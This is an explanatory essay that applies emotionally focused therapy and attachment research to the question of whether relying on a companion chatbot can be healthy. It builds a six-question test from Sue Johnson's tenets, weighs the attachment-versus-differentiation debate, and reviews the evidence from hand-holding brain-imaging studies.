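# Can a chatbot be a "safe other"? Emotionally focused therapy's view of healthy reliance, applied to companion AI

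## What are attachment, emotionally focused therapy and companion AI?

Emotionally focused therapy is a psychotherapy best known as a treatment for couples, which the psychologists Sue Johnson and Leslie Greenberg developed in the 1980s. Johnson's version is based on attachment theory, which studies people's bonds with those they turn to for safety and comfort. In her view, adults steady their emotions mainly through these bonds, and their reliance on another person is healthy when it leaves them calmer and more able to act. Companion chatbots are conversational AI systems that companies build, or people use, for a continuing emotional relationship. Some users turn to them for much the same comfort that Johnson thought people get from close bonds.

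In an invented example, Helen, a pharmacist, makes a mistake at work, and her manager corrects her in front of customers. She gets home still shaking, opens an app on her phone and types out the whole story. The chatbot replies warmly, without criticism, and asks which part hurt most. Half an hour later she is calm enough to cook dinner. If a call to her sister had calmed her just as well, hardly anyone would worry about it. Is her reliance on the app the same healthy dependence with an unusual partner, or an imitation that feels the same while it lasts?

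Helen's calm doesn't show which answer is right, because we would expect her to be calm in either case. Emotionally focused therapy has no published test for chatbots, so any judgment about her evening has to be reconstructed from what Johnson wrote about people. Johnson's account begins with the British psychiatrist John Bowlby.

### Bowlby's attachment system

In 1950 the World Health Organization hired Bowlby to report on the mental health of homeless children. He found a good deal of evidence that losing a mother's care harmed children, but no theory that explained why. The usual view was that a baby becomes attached to its mother because she feeds it. Bowlby points out in *The Role of Attachment in Personality Development and Psychopathology* that if this were true, a child of one or two should take readily to anyone with food, but children that age don't. Research on animals also counted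 against this view. Konrad Lorenz had described ducklings and goslings that bond to a mother even though they find their own food. Harry Harlow and a colleague later found that infant rhesus monkeys preferred a soft dummy mother without food to a hard one that supplied it.

Bowlby proposed that attachment is a motive distinct from hunger and sex. He defined attachment behaviour as whatever a person does to get or stay close to a particular individual whom they see as "better able to cope with the world". Psychologists call that individual an attachment figure. People show the behaviour most strongly when they are frightened, tired or ill, and it subsides when they are comforted and cared for. Bowlby thought its biological function was protection and that it lasted for life.

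Fraley and Shaver (2000), in *Adult Romantic Attachment*, describe the mechanism as a control system that regulates closeness much as a thermostat regulates temperature. A child keeps checking whether the caregiver is nearby and responsive. If so, the child plays and explores. A threat to the child (illness, a fright) or to the relationship (a separation) makes the child anxious. The child then seeks the caregiver, at first perhaps only by looking around, at worst by crying and clinging. Once they are close again, the child stops seeking and goes back to playing. Helen's evening fits this sequence well enough: a humiliation, a search for comfort, then calm and dinner. Many other sources of comfort, such as a hot bath, would fit it too, so researchers need a way to tell an attachment from a mere source of relief.

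Researchers generally identify attachment by four markers. People try to stay in contact with the person they are attached to, their attachment figure, which is called proximity maintenance. When they are distressed, they use the attachment figure as a safe haven, turning to them for comfort and protection. At other times the figure is a secure base, because knowing that support is available gives people the confidence to explore, take risks and act alone. When the figure is lost or out of reach, they feel separation distress, which includes protest, longing and grief.

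A bond can have some of these markers without the others. Fraley and Shaver consider a relationship the best candidate for a true attachment when it provides closeness, a safe haven and a secure base together. They also describe work by Cindy Hazan and colleagues on how these functions pass from parents to friends and partners as people grow up, with closeness moving first, then safe haven, then secure base. In young adults, a romantic attachment took about two years to form on average. By this standard, Helen's example shows little more than that an app can serve as a safe haven for one evening.

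The sociologist Robert Weiss proposed that prolonged distress after a relationship ends may be the best sign that the relationship was an attachment. Yet, as Fraley and Shaver note, anxious people suffer more from separations and losses, so on this measure the least secure people could appear the most attached. Heavy grief over a lost chatbot would therefore be decent evidence of a bond, but we couldn't reliably infer from it that the bond was good.

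Bowlby's definition of an attachment figure requires an identified individual, and it's debatable whether a chatbot qualifies. But the theory has never required the figure to be physically present. In *Attachment Theory in Practice*, Johnson (2019) counts parents, siblings, longtime close friends, mates and spiritual figures as attachment figures. She does require that the person regard the figure as special and irreplaceable.

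Bowlby deliberately avoided the word "dependency" for attachment. He thought it sounded like a fault and did not imply a bond with a few preferred people, and no one had credited it with a useful biological function. Johnson reclaimed the word, calling reliance that strengthens a person "effective dependency".

### From infants to adults

Bowlby always held that adults have attachments, but researchers had mostly studied infants. That changed when Hazan and Shaver (1987) argued, in *Romantic Love Conceptualized as an Attachment Process*, that the system that ties a baby to its mother also ties lovers to each other. Adults feel safer when a partner is near and responsive, turn to the partner when they are ill or upset, and work more confidently when the relationship is sound. Hazan and Shaver also counted baby talk among the parallels.

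To study differences between people, they wrote three short self-descriptions modelled on patterns that the psychologist Mary Ainsworth had observed in infants. Respondents chose the one that best matched their romantic history. The secure description was of someone who finds it fairly easy to get close to others and doesn't worry about abandonment. The avoidant one included the sentence "I am nervous when anyone gets too close", and the anxious one "I often worry that my partner doesn't really love me". People's choices went together with their beliefs about love and their memories of their parents. (Memories are weaker evidence than observation, of course, since an unhappy adult may remember an unhappier childhood.)

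Later work suggested that the three types were too crude, and that people vary by degree along two dimensions. One dimension is attachment anxiety, a fear of abandonment that leads people to seek more and more reassurance. Johnson describes a client named Andrew who panics when he starts to feel rejected by his wife, Sarah. Sarah sees a string of aggressive demands and withdraws, which confirms his fear. The other dimension is attachment avoidance, a discomfort with closeness and with needing anyone. In *Romantic Love as an Attachment Process*, Brubacher and Johnson give the example of George, who has been married to Dianne for 32 years. When Dianne pleads for his support, he hears that he has failed her and retreats, in the past into drinking and gambling and more recently into his 12-step groups. Avoidant people may look self-sufficient, but Johnson cites evidence that they feel a good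 deal of distress below the surface. On the questionnaires now in use, a secure person is someone who scores low on both dimensions.

These habits come from what attachment researchers call working models, which are learned expectations about whether others can be counted on and whether one deserves their care. One of Johnson's clients had never expected anyone to love him and assumed that his wife had married him by mistake. He hid from her for years and she left, so his expectation was partly self-fulfilling. Hazan and Shaver thought such models were highly resistant to change. Johnson is more hopeful, and cites a study in which 22% of partners changed their attachment orientation between three months before their wedding and eighteen months after it. Most partners didn't change, but the study does show that new experience can matter.

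Researchers generally assume that every infant is attached to its main caregiver, but adult romantic partners may not be attached to each other. Fraley and Shaver criticize the original theory of romantic attachment for overlooking this. They object in particular to treating any relationship beyond some arbitrary length as an attachment. Similarly, someone who has opened an app every day for a year may not be attached to it.

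According to Johnson, adult bonds also depend less on physical closeness than infant ones, since an adult can draw comfort from just thinking of a loved one. That makes it easier to believe that words on a screen could be enough for Helen. But adult bonds are also more reciprocal, which makes it harder to believe. Each partner sometimes needs care and sometimes gives it, and Helen's sister also has bad days when she needs support.

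### Emotionally focused therapy

When Johnson and Greenberg began their work, the best-tested treatments for troubled couples were behavioural. Therapists taught spouses to communicate and negotiate, on the theory that a relationship is a kind of exchange. Johnson and Greenberg (1987), in *Emotionally Focused Marital Therapy*, argued that a marriage is better understood as an emotional bond, and that couples' fights are really about how secure that bond is. If so, teaching couples to negotiate will not help much. Johnson and Greenberg's approach borrowed experiential therapy's close attention to what a client feels in the session. It also borrowed systemic therapy's idea that each partner's behaviour keeps the other's going, as when a wife attacks because her husband withdraws, and her attacks make him withdraw further.

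Johnson and Greenberg give the example of a couple who disagree over a country cottage. To the wife, the cottage represents her husband's withdrawal from her. We can imagine her complaining about the cottage and him going quiet to keep the peace, when his silence is what she was afraid of. They could argue about weekends and running costs for years without addressing the real question, which Johnson phrases as "Are you there for me?" Her shorthand for what makes the answer yes is A.R.E., which stands for accessibility, responsiveness and emotional engagement. Johnson and Greenberg write that once the wife feels sure of her husband, the couple can settle the disagreement easily.

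The original version of the therapy had nine steps. The Society of Clinical Psychology's *Relationship Distress With Spouse or Intimate Partner* describes three stages, which typically take 8 to 20 sessions. George and Dianne went through all three. In the first stage, de-escalation, the therapist helps the couple see their cycle of attack and retreat as the problem, rather than each other. This stage takes roughly three quarters of the sessions. Dianne realized that her anger covered loneliness and a fear that she did not matter to George. George admitted that he shut down when he felt sure he had already lost her.

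The second stage restructures the bond. The therapist asks the partners to turn to each other and voice these fears and needs directly, in exercises called enactments. George asked Dianne to assure him that she could love him even when he let her down, and Dianne asked him to move closer when she was lonely. In the third stage, consolidation, a couple uses the new security to deal with everyday problems. Brubacher and Johnson report that George and Dianne became effective sources of comfort for each other. Both practise the method and chose the case themselves, so it is only an illustration, but it shows that they consider therapy successful when each partner can ask for comfort and give it.

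Trials provide better evidence. The Society of Clinical Psychology, a division of the American Psychological Association, rates the research support for emotionally focused therapy as strong under its 1998 criteria, which require two well-designed studies by independent investigators. A re-evaluation under its stricter 2015 criteria is still pending. The rating concerns distressed couples in treatment, so it does not show whether Johnson's picture of healthy dependence extends to software.

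Two other methods have confusingly similar names. Greenberg later developed emotion-focused therapy, mainly a treatment for individuals. Elliott and Greenberg (2016), in *Humanistic-Experiential Psychotherapy in Practice*, explain that its founders first called it process-experiential therapy and that the present name caught on from the late 1990s, including for some versions of the couples therapy. The therapy aims to transform painful emotions by bringing out more useful ones, such as self-compassion in place of shame. York University describes Greenberg's work with couples as dealing with threats to a partner's identity as well as to attachment, whereas Johnson put attachment first. Emotional Freedom Techniques, in which people tap on acupressure points while thinking about a fear or a trauma, has the same initials but is otherwise unrelated.

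### Companion chatbots

In the Harvard Business School working paper *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) distinguishes AI companions from ordinary AI assistants by three features: their replies are empathetic rather than neutral, they have no specific task to finish, and their makers design them for long-term relationships. He also argues that users show all four markers of attachment, though he acknowledges that the evidence for a secure base is the most tentative.

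His definition depends on what a chatbot was designed for, which is too narrow for a question about reliance. If Helen had typed her story into ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose assistant, and kept doing so after every bad day, her situation would be much the same. Some people do use ChatGPT this way, and some who wrote about it as an attachment partner complained online when OpenAI replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5. So a companion chatbot is better defined as any conversational AI system that someone builds or uses for a continuing emotional relationship.

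For the purpose-built platforms De Freitas gives these figures:

| Platform | Users |
|---|---|
| XiaoIce | over 660 million |
| Character.AI | 28 million (active) |
| Chai | 4 million |
| Replika | 2.5 million |

Adding these counts together would be a mistake. He gives no dates for them, and only Character.AI's is explicitly a count of active users, so the others may include people who tried the product only once. The table also leaves out everyone who uses a general assistant as a companion. It supports only the rough claim that the products have reached a very large number of people, an unknown fraction of whom have anything like a bond.

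Surveys measure actual habits more directly. De Freitas summarizes one that Robb and Mann conducted for Common Sense Media in April and May 2025, with a nationally representative sample of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17. Of these teenagers, 72% had used an AI companion at least once, 52% used one at least a few times a month, and 13% used one daily. Only 12% used one for emotional or mental health support, so most teenage use is not like Helen's. Still, a third of the sample had at some point discussed something serious with an AI companion instead of a person.

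## How does the therapy tell healthy reliance from unhealthy?

Johnson (2003), in *Introduction to Attachment*, wrote that there is no such thing as overdependency or complete independence from other people. There is only effective dependency, which makes a person more confident and autonomous, and ineffective dependency, which doesn't. The survey of teenagers counted how often they use AI companions, but Johnson would not have inferred from daily use alone that a teenager has a problem.

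Johnson denies that people can be overdependent, but she could still agree that something is wrong when a woman rings her sister nine times a day. Clinicians use labels such as "enmeshment" and "codependency" for behaviour that Johnson regards as extreme attachment anxiety, in people whose fears are repeatedly triggered. On her account, the woman keeps ringing because the earlier calls didn't settle her fear. The remedy for this ineffective dependence is a call that does settle it, after which the woman will probably want fewer calls anyway. Simply rationing the calls, which would make sense if she depended too much on her sister, might make her worse.

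### Johnson's tenets

In *Attachment*, the opening chapter of *Attachment Theory in Practice*, Johnson (2019) sets out ten core tenets of attachment theory. Neither the number nor the selection is canonical. Her 2003 chapter also lists ten tenets, but not all the same ones, and only the 2019 list includes the reciprocity of adult bonds as a tenet. Six of the 2019 tenets bear directly on healthy reliance.

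The first is that people seek closeness throughout their lives to particular others they consider irreplaceable. General sociability doesn't meet this need, which is strongest under threat, pain or uncertainty. The second is that a predictable connection with such a person calms the nervous system and creates a safe haven. Predictability matters because a boy whose father comforts him on some nights and ignores him on others can't learn to expect comfort.

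The fourth tenet concerns the secure base, and Johnson illustrates it from her own life. At 22 she left England for Canada, where she knew no one and had only a vague idea of how she would get by. She attributes the decision partly to her father, who over the years had accepted her mistakes and reassured her when she had doubts. As a result, she came to believe that she could count on other people and could survive a failure. He also promised to find the money for her to come home if life in North America was too hard.

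This is one person's memory, and she advocated the theory. Another daughter might have left just as boldly to get away from a cold father. But the story shows what she means by effective dependency. Her reliance on her father showed in how far from him she could go, so counting their conversations would not have measured it. Part of his support was concrete, since he offered to pay the fare.

The fifth tenet is that the security of a bond depends on how accessible, responsive and engaged (A.R.E.) the relying person perceives the other to be. Johnson doesn't define the three qualities separately there, but in *My, How Couples Therapy has Changed! Attachment, Love and Science* she lists three questions behind couples' fights that match them fairly well. "Are you there for me?" is about accessibility, "Will you turn towards me and respond to me?" is about responsiveness, and "Do I matter to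 you?" is about engagement. This pairing is an inference, and Johnson also uses the first question as shorthand for all three. One quality can be present without the others. Johnson noted in 2003 that an attachment figure can be in the room but emotionally absent, and she thought that even an angry response was better than none.

The eighth tenet is that securely attached people admit they need someone, reach out clearly, and then trust the response and take it in. A good attachment figure is therefore not enough if the person can't take in the comfort offered. The tenth tenet is that adult bonds are more reciprocal than children's. In Johnson's view, being able to rely on someone also makes a person better at supporting others, since secure people tend to pay closer attention to a partner and give more responsive care.

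### How reliance goes wrong

Suppose a husband comes home and hardly speaks. In *Made to Measure*, Johnson and Whiffen (1999) contrast a secure wife, who may conclude that he has had a hard day, with an anxious one, who concludes that he doesn't love her and that she is unlovable. If his silences set off that fear evening after evening, she may demand reassurance in a hostile way, for example by threatening to leave unless he comforts her. He then backs away, as Sarah did from Andrew.

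Johnson and Whiffen point out that a partner with a rigid working model may not see or trust a good response. The wife hears her husband say he loves her, doubts it within the hour and asks again. She relies on him heavily but ineffectively, because his reassurance never changes what she expects. From outside, it can be hard to tell whether she is getting poor support or failing to absorb good support, and the two problems need different remedies.

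Avoidant people go wrong by denying their need for others. Johnson and Whiffen write that avoidant people turn their attention from the relationship to objects and practical tasks. They may talk openly when stress is low, but they pull back when they or their partners feel vulnerable, which is when support would help most. Johnson counts this sort of self-sufficiency as a liability, so by her standard, never asking anyone for help is not healthy independence.

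Some people alternate between the two patterns, typically because someone they loved and turned to for comfort also hurt them. Johnson and Whiffen think each of these habits began as a reasonable way to keep a connection with a caregiver who responded poorly. They don't consider the habits pathological in themselves, but think they do damage when a person applies them rigidly to new relationships.

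Brubacher and Johnson extend the idea much further, interpreting depression, anxiety, substance use and conflict between partners as ineffective attempts to cope with separation distress. That may help a therapist sympathize with a client, but an explanation that fits so many problems is difficult to test. One could describe almost any heavy chatbot use in the same terms without learning whether the description was true. Observable signs of ineffective dependency would be better.

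### The Secure Base Scoring System

Johnson mentions a measure that supplies some of those signs, the Secure Base Scoring System. Crowell, Treboux and colleagues developed it in *Assessing secure base behavior in adulthood* (2002) by videotaping 157 engaged couples as they tried to solve a problem together. They adapted the system from Mary Ainsworth's analyses of how infants use their parents for support and how parents provide it.

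Burgess Moser (2012) describes the procedure in *The Cognitive-Affective and Behavioural Impact of Emotionally Focused Couple Therapy*, a doctoral thesis that Johnson supervised. A couple discusses a conflict for 15 minutes on camera, and trained coders rate each partner on several seven-point scales. Four measure how the partner uses support. A high scorer expresses distress clearly, shows that they expect the other to help, and is satisfied with the other's efforts to comfort them. Another four measure how the partner gives support. A high scorer on these notices the other's distress, interprets it correctly and responds sensitively.

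In an earlier sample of engaged couples, people classified as secure by an interview about their childhoods averaged 4.5 for both using and giving support, while insecure people averaged 3.4 for using it and 3.3 for giving it. But scores varied so much within each group (the standard deviations were about 1.6) that many insecure people must have outscored secure ones. Crowell and colleagues also found that their ratings predicted how people's relationships were going better than a conventional rating of communication did alone, especially for women. The ratings therefore seem to measure more than communication skill.

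Burgess Moser then used it on 32 couples before emotionally focused therapy and on the 27 who returned for a second taped discussion afterwards. Scores improved for both using support (effect size 0.76) and giving it (0.60). The coders did not know which tapes were recorded before the therapy. But the study had no untreated comparison group, so some of the improvement might have happened without the therapy.

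Half of this system would be usable for a chatbot user. Coders could judge whether Helen, the pharmacist, stated her distress clearly and let the reply calm her. They could not judge how well she recognized the chatbot's distress unless it had some. Despite its name, the system also doesn't show whether either partner does anything bolder the next day, because coders watch only fifteen minutes of conversation.

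Attachment researchers describe a longer sequence called the secure base script. *Heritability of children's Secure Base Script Knowledge in middle childhood* lists its eight steps. Someone is busy with the world, meets a threat, and signals a need for help. An attachment figure recognizes the signal and offers support, which the person accepts. The support deals with the threat, the distress subsides, and the person returns to what they were doing. Helen's evening stops at about the seventh step, or perhaps just after it if we count cooking dinner. We would have to follow her back to the pharmacy to see the eighth step fully.

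### Six questions

Johnson never wrote a test for telling healthy reliance from unhealthy, but we can derive one from these tenets. It consists of six questions about a person and whoever or whatever they rely on.

| Question | What it asks | Tenet in the 2019 chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort | Does turning to the figure in distress leave the person calmer? | Safe haven (2); taking comfort in (8) |
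| Secure base | Does the reliance make the person more confident and more able to act alone? | Secure base (4) |
| Accessibility | Can the person count on reaching the figure when it matters? | A.R.E. (5); predictable connection (2) |
| Responsiveness | Does the figure respond to what the person needs? | A.R.E. (5) |
| Engagement | Is the figure emotionally involved, so that the person matters to it? | A.R.E. (5) |
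| Mutuality | Does care go both ways? | Reciprocity of adult bonds (10) |

The questions about comfort and a secure base closely follow Johnson's text. The main addition is using her descriptions of what good bonds do to check whether a particular bond is good.

The accessibility question involves a little more inference. Johnson speaks of predictable connection with an irreplaceable figure, so it seems fair to ask whether the same figure will still be there next year, as well as whether someone picks up the phone tonight. The responsiveness question rests on the inference that a need can differ from a request. Emotionally focused therapists routinely assume this. When an anxious wife threatens to leave, they look for the fear behind the threat, and they would not call her husband responsive for helping her leave.

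The reconstruction is weakest on mutuality. The tenth tenet only describes adult bonds. Johnson writes elsewhere that mutual accessibility and responsiveness shape a secure connection, but it doesn't follow that one-way reliance is unhealthy. A small child relies on a parent without giving such care in return, and that reliance is healthy. Even in Johnson's best example of effective dependency, her emigration, the support went from her father to her. A relationship that fails only on mutuality differs from a good marriage, but we would need a further argument to conclude that it harms anyone.

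The six questions are about whether relying on a bond does someone good. None of them covers irreplaceability, the subject of the first tenet, or separation distress, because these help to determine whether a bond is an attachment at all. People can be deeply attached to a figure who does them no good.

Johnson doesn't say how to weigh these questions against each other or how well a relationship must do on them to count as healthy. But she defines effective dependency by its effect on confidence and autonomy, which suggests that the secure base question should count most. A relationship that soothed someone every night while the rest of his life shrank would not meet her definition.

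### Sam and Kate

Part of a therapy session in Johnson's article on how couples therapy has changed shows how the questions work in practice. The clients, Sam and Kate, are an older couple. For the first few years, Sam would not commit and left Kate feeling humiliated and excluded, especially in social situations. He now says he wants to be with her, but she can't bring herself to trust him and move back in. They have just fought after a party.

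For most of the session, Kate can't take comfort from Sam. He puts his hand on her arm, and she tells the therapist that she can't feel its warmth. When old fears come back, she goes numb. By the end, she has told him what she needs and he has moved closer. She leans into his shoulder and, at least for that moment, takes comfort from him.

Sam's accessibility was poor for years because he insisted on keeping an "escape route". It has improved, but he still turns away when he feels discouraged, and Kate takes this as giving up on them. He also has trouble with responsiveness. When she is hurt, he tends to explain his past behaviour, but she wants him to listen to the hurt and help her with it. He agrees to try but admits he isn't sure how.

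The underlying issue in the fight about the party is engagement. Kate says she was expendable to Sam. He answers that he is reaching out from the heart and that she is dangerous for him too. Calling her dangerous is good evidence of engagement, since she could hardly be dangerous to him if he didn't care. It also bears on mutuality, because it shows that Sam has fears too. The therapist acknowledges those fears, and Kate can see that Sam is struggling to be there. However, the excerpt doesn't show her comforting him, so the evidence of mutuality is incomplete.

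The secure base question remains unanswered. To answer it, we would need to know whether Kate walked into the next party with less dread, or took on something difficult that had nothing to do with Sam. We can't learn that from an embrace in a therapist's office or a warm exchange on a phone.

### Perceived support and spiritual figures

Kate's numbness reveals an ambiguity in Johnson's account. Sam was engaged before Kate could perceive it, but Johnson defines A.R.E. by what the relying person perceives. By her definition, the bond was insecure for as long as Kate felt nothing. Someone might also perceive engagement in a partner who has none, as victims of romance fraud do. Johnson's account leaves unclear whether that person's bond is secure until the fraud comes to light.

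Johnson had little reason to settle whether perceived engagement is enough, because her clients' partners were people in the same room, and the therapist could help each partner test their beliefs about the other. With a chatbot, the gap between perceived and actual engagement could be very wide and last for years. If perception is enough, any app that convinces its users that it is engaged counts as engaged.

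Other parts of her theory suggest that perception is not enough. In 2003 she endorsed Bowlby's view that working models are useful only if people keep them open to revision and up to date, and in 2019 she warned that rigid ones distort what people perceive in their relationships. She was mainly thinking of people who expect too little of others, but an outdated model can also lead people to expect too much, which leaves them unprepared when help doesn't come. It therefore makes sense to ask the accessibility, responsiveness and engagement questions about both what the user perceives and what the chatbot actually provides.

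A second ambiguity is who can be an attachment figure. Johnson's 2019 list includes a "spiritual figure". This could mean a priest or a teacher, but she probably means God too, since she discusses research on people's bonds with God later in the chapter. Mikulincer and Shaver (2023), in *Attachment Theory Expanded*, include therapists and managers among the people from whom adults seek protection and support, and note that owners may seek comfort from pets. If the category is this broad, lacking a body or language doesn't rule a candidate out. But believers generally think that God really cares about them, which brings back the problem of perceived and actual engagement. The list therefore does little more than make it harder to dismiss a chatbot at the outset.

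### The case for differentiation

Some therapists think Johnson has the wrong picture of maturity. Murray Bowen, a pioneer of family therapy, called his alternative differentiation of self, the ability to remain a distinct person within a close emotional system such as a family. In *Differentiation of Self or the I Position*, notes for lectures he gave in 1970, Bowen (2025) contrasted differentiation with mere emotional distancing. According to The Bowen Center's *Differentiation of Self*, a well-differentiated person recognizes a "realistic dependence on others" but can stay calm and think clearly when criticized or rejected.

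David Schnarch built a couples treatment called crucible therapy on Bowen's ideas but was much more hostile to attachment-based therapy. In The Couples Institute's *More on The Great Attachment Debate*, the couples therapist Ellyn Bader summarizes an interview in which he argued that such therapy promotes dependence at the expense of resilience. He thought many partners are already too fused with each other and that more closeness is the wrong remedy. He also thought talk of attachment wounds excused bad behaviour too easily. A handout by Brotherson on Schnarch's method recommends developing a sense of self that doesn't depend on other people's validation and learning to soothe one's own emotions.

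On Schnarch's view, the difference between Helen's app and her sister would matter much less, because either way she relies on someone or something else to calm her instead of calming herself. He might worry more about the app if it approved of everything she did, since she could come to need the approval.

Johnson replies that closeness and separateness don't conflict, as Schnarch thinks they do. People define themselves with others, she wrote, "not from others", and the more securely connected they are, the more separate they can be. She cites research in which securely attached people had a clearer and more positive sense of self, and a study of people highly exposed to the September 11 attacks. Eighteen months later, the securely attached among them were coping and growing, while insecure survivors had significant mental health problems. These correlations fit her view, but it may instead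 be that a firm sense of self makes it easier to form secure bonds, which is roughly what Schnarch would predict.

Treatment research doesn't settle whether Johnson's or Schnarch's account of maturity is correct either. Controlled trials support Johnson's emotionally focused therapy, whereas Public Square Magazine's *Christian Marriage Counseling and Crucible Therapy* (2025), an article critical of Schnarch, argues there is little evidence his method works. That is a good reason for a distressed couple to choose Johnson's therapy. But the trials tested only whether couples got better, and a treatment can work for reasons other than the ones its founder gives.

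Bader's position is in between. She agrees that attachment explains a good deal of couples' fighting and withdrawal, and that partners who feel more secure may give each other more freedom. But she doubts Johnson's belief that differentiation follows naturally from security, because she says she has never seen a hostile, highly distressed couple differentiate successfully without a skilled therapist's help. Her evidence is clinical experience, as was much of Johnson's. Hardy and Fisher (2018), in *Attachment Versus Differentiation*, find that both theories are about balancing individuality and connection but offer different ideas of how a healthy couple should function. The dispute continues in *Balanced parenting* (2025), which urges parents to move from attachment thinking to Bowen's.

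Johnson and Schnarch would agree about one test of Helen's reliance, which is what happens if the app is down on the evening after her next bad day. Johnson would expect a securely attached person to draw some comfort from thinking of someone who cares about her, and Schnarch would want Helen to calm herself. Both would be concerned if she couldn't cope. They disagree about the evenings when help is available, because Johnson sees nothing immature in seeking it. Johnson's case is stronger if a trusted person can calm an adult's fear in a way the adult can't easily manage alone, and researchers have tested this directly.

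## Does a trusted person regulate an adult's emotions?

In 2003 Johnson called a sense of connection with a loved one "a primary inbuilt emotional regulation device". She was describing co-regulation, in which contact with one person steadies another's emotions and bodily arousal. If she was right, Schnarch was asking adults to do alone something that people are built to do together. The common experience of feeling calmer after a hug is weak evidence of co-regulation with a loved one, because we might have calmed down anyway, or a hug from anybody might have worked. Researchers can test these explanations by frightening people in a controlled way and varying who is with them.

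### Holding a husband's hand

The best-known experiment of this kind is Coan, Schaefer and Davidson's *Lending a Hand* (2006). They recruited 16 happily married couples around Madison, Wisconsin, and put the wives in a functional MRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Each wife saw a red X when she had a 20% chance of an electric shock to one ankle, and a blue O when she had none. After each symbol, she waited four to ten seconds to find out. She went through 24 of these trials holding her husband's hand, 24 holding the hand of a man she couldn't see and hadn't met, and 24 holding no one's hand. The order varied from wife to wife. After each set, she rated how unpleasant it had felt and how agitated she was.

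The researchers first found the brain areas that were more active after a red X than after a blue O when a wife had no hand to hold. They then checked whether holding a hand reduced that difference. They left out the trials in which a shock came, because people move when shocked, so the scans measured the dread of pain rather than pain itself.

Wives found the wait much less unpleasant when they held their husband's hand than when they held no hand. The effect size (partial eta squared) was 0.52, so the hand accounted for about half of the variation in ratings, after setting aside stable differences between the wives. They also found the wait less unpleasant with their husband's hand than with the stranger's, with an effect size of 0.24. Holding either hand seemed to reduce agitation a little, but neither difference was statistically significant.

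The brain scans showed a similar pattern. Holding a husband's hand reduced the response to threat in six areas, and holding a stranger's hand reduced it in four of those six. The right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that is active during deliberate self-control, was also less active with the husband than with the stranger.

The finding that best fits Johnson's theory is that wives who rated their marriage more highly showed less response to threat while holding their husband's hand. This pattern appeared in three brain areas, with correlations between −0.46 and −0.59. One was the hypothalamus, which helps control the release of stress hormones. The pattern did not appear with the stranger's hand, so the bond seems to have mattered as well as the touch. But with 16 people, only the strongest correlation was statistically significant on its own. The couples were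 also all unusually happy, and Coan and colleagues warned that the results might not hold for less happy couples.

### A larger replication

In *Relationship status and perceived support in the social regulation of neural responses*, Coan, Beckes and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment with 110 people in their mid-twenties, a little over half of them men. Each brought a partner of the opposite sex. About a quarter of the partners were spouses, and the rest were live-in partners, dating partners, or friends.

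Holding a familiar hand had a clearer effect on the brain than on feelings. Compared with being alone, it roughly halved the response to threat in the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and one other area. But when people rated their feelings on a nine-point scale, where higher is worse, they averaged 5.0 with their partner's hand and 5.3 alone, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.08). Their ratings of agitation were almost identical in all three conditions. According to the paper's abstract, a familiar partner's hand reduces subjective distress, but the evidence is solid only in comparison with a stranger's hand.

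This time, holding a stranger's hand left people's response to threat about where it was when they were alone, and they felt worse (5.9). Coan and colleagues point out that the new sample was more diverse in race and income, and that some people may be warier of strangers than the wives in Madison were. The first study may also have been too small to give a reliable answer.

Friends seemed to help as much as spouses did. This doesn't fit easily with attachment theory, which gives attachment figures a special role, because few people are attached to every friend they could bring to a laboratory. But with fewer than 30 pairs of each kind, the researchers had little confidence that there was no difference. *Social domain based modulation of neural responses to threat* did find a difference, in 42 women who faced the threat of shock with either a romantic partner or a friend present. The response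 of the amygdala, a region involved in fear, fell over time with the partner relative to the friend.

Participants in the 2017 experiment also rated how much support they could generally expect from family, friends and partners. Those who expected more support showed a weaker response to threat in several brain areas, but only while holding their partner's hand. In one area, the correlation was −0.33 when they held their partner's hand and close to zero when they were alone. This suggests that the effect of holding a hand depends partly on how much support a person expects from others, although a correlation can't prove that.

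The results don't seem to be limited to people waiting for an electric shock, which differs from everyday stress. In *Soothing the emotional brain*, Kraus, Frick and colleagues (2019) showed people a picture of someone close to them who had died. Holding a romantic partner's hand comforted them and lowered activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, which also responds to threat.

### Scans before and after couple therapy

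If the quality of a bond matters, improving a poor one should make holding a partner's hand more soothing. Johnson, Burgess Moser and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Soothing the Threatened Brain* by scanning women in moderately unhappy relationships before and after emotionally focused therapy. The set-up was nearly the same as in the 2006 study. Fifteen therapists whom Johnson had trained saw the couples for an average of 23 sessions, and 23 couples completed the study.

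The couples' average score on a standard measure of relationship quality rose from 81 to 96. That is a clear improvement, but any score below 100 counted as a sign of distress in the 2006 study, where happy couples averaged about 126. After therapy, the women felt less negative and less agitated while holding their partner's hand. Their brains also responded less to threat while they held hands, mainly among the women whose relationships had been worst.

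The study had no untreated comparison group, so Johnson and colleagues used the other two conditions, holding a stranger's hand and being alone, as a substitute. They reasoned that therapy should greatly change the effect of a partner's hand, slightly change the effect of a stranger's, and barely change the response when alone. If the women had merely got used to the scanner, we would expect the response to fall in all three conditions.

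This is a reasonable approach, but it only partly worked. In several areas, including parts of the prefrontal cortex, the response when alone rose after therapy, so part of the apparent benefit of a partner's hand in those areas came from that rise. The women with the poorest relationships also changed most, and people with extreme scores tend to move towards the average when measured again, even without treatment. Scanning couples on a waiting list twice would have dealt with both problems. The researchers acknowledge that a separate control group would have been better.

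Johnson later cited the study as showing that couple therapy can reduce the brain's response to the fear and pain of electric shock. The scans fit her theory, but they can't show that the therapy caused the reduction.

### How well does the therapy work?

The evidence that the therapy makes couples happier is stronger than the evidence about their brains. Johnson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which 70% to 73% of couples were no longer distressed by the end of treatment. The average effect size was 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychotherapy. They also cite an early trial in which the therapy did better than behavioural marital therapy, and follow-ups in which couples kept their gains for two or three years.

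These figures should be discounted somewhat. The meta-analysis dates from 1999, and Johnson and Greenberg co-wrote it. People who invent a treatment often get better results with it than others do, partly because they believe in it and train and supervise the therapists well. In the 2013 study, Johnson supervised the therapists every month, and two raters judged 93.5% of the therapist statements they coded to be specific to the method. Couples who find a therapist on their own may not get the same treatment.

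In her 2019 chapter, Johnson rejects the meta-analytic finding that all psychotherapies work about equally well, arguing that researchers reached it by mixing studies of varying quality into a "soup". Her objection is reasonable, but it also applies to averages that favour her own method.

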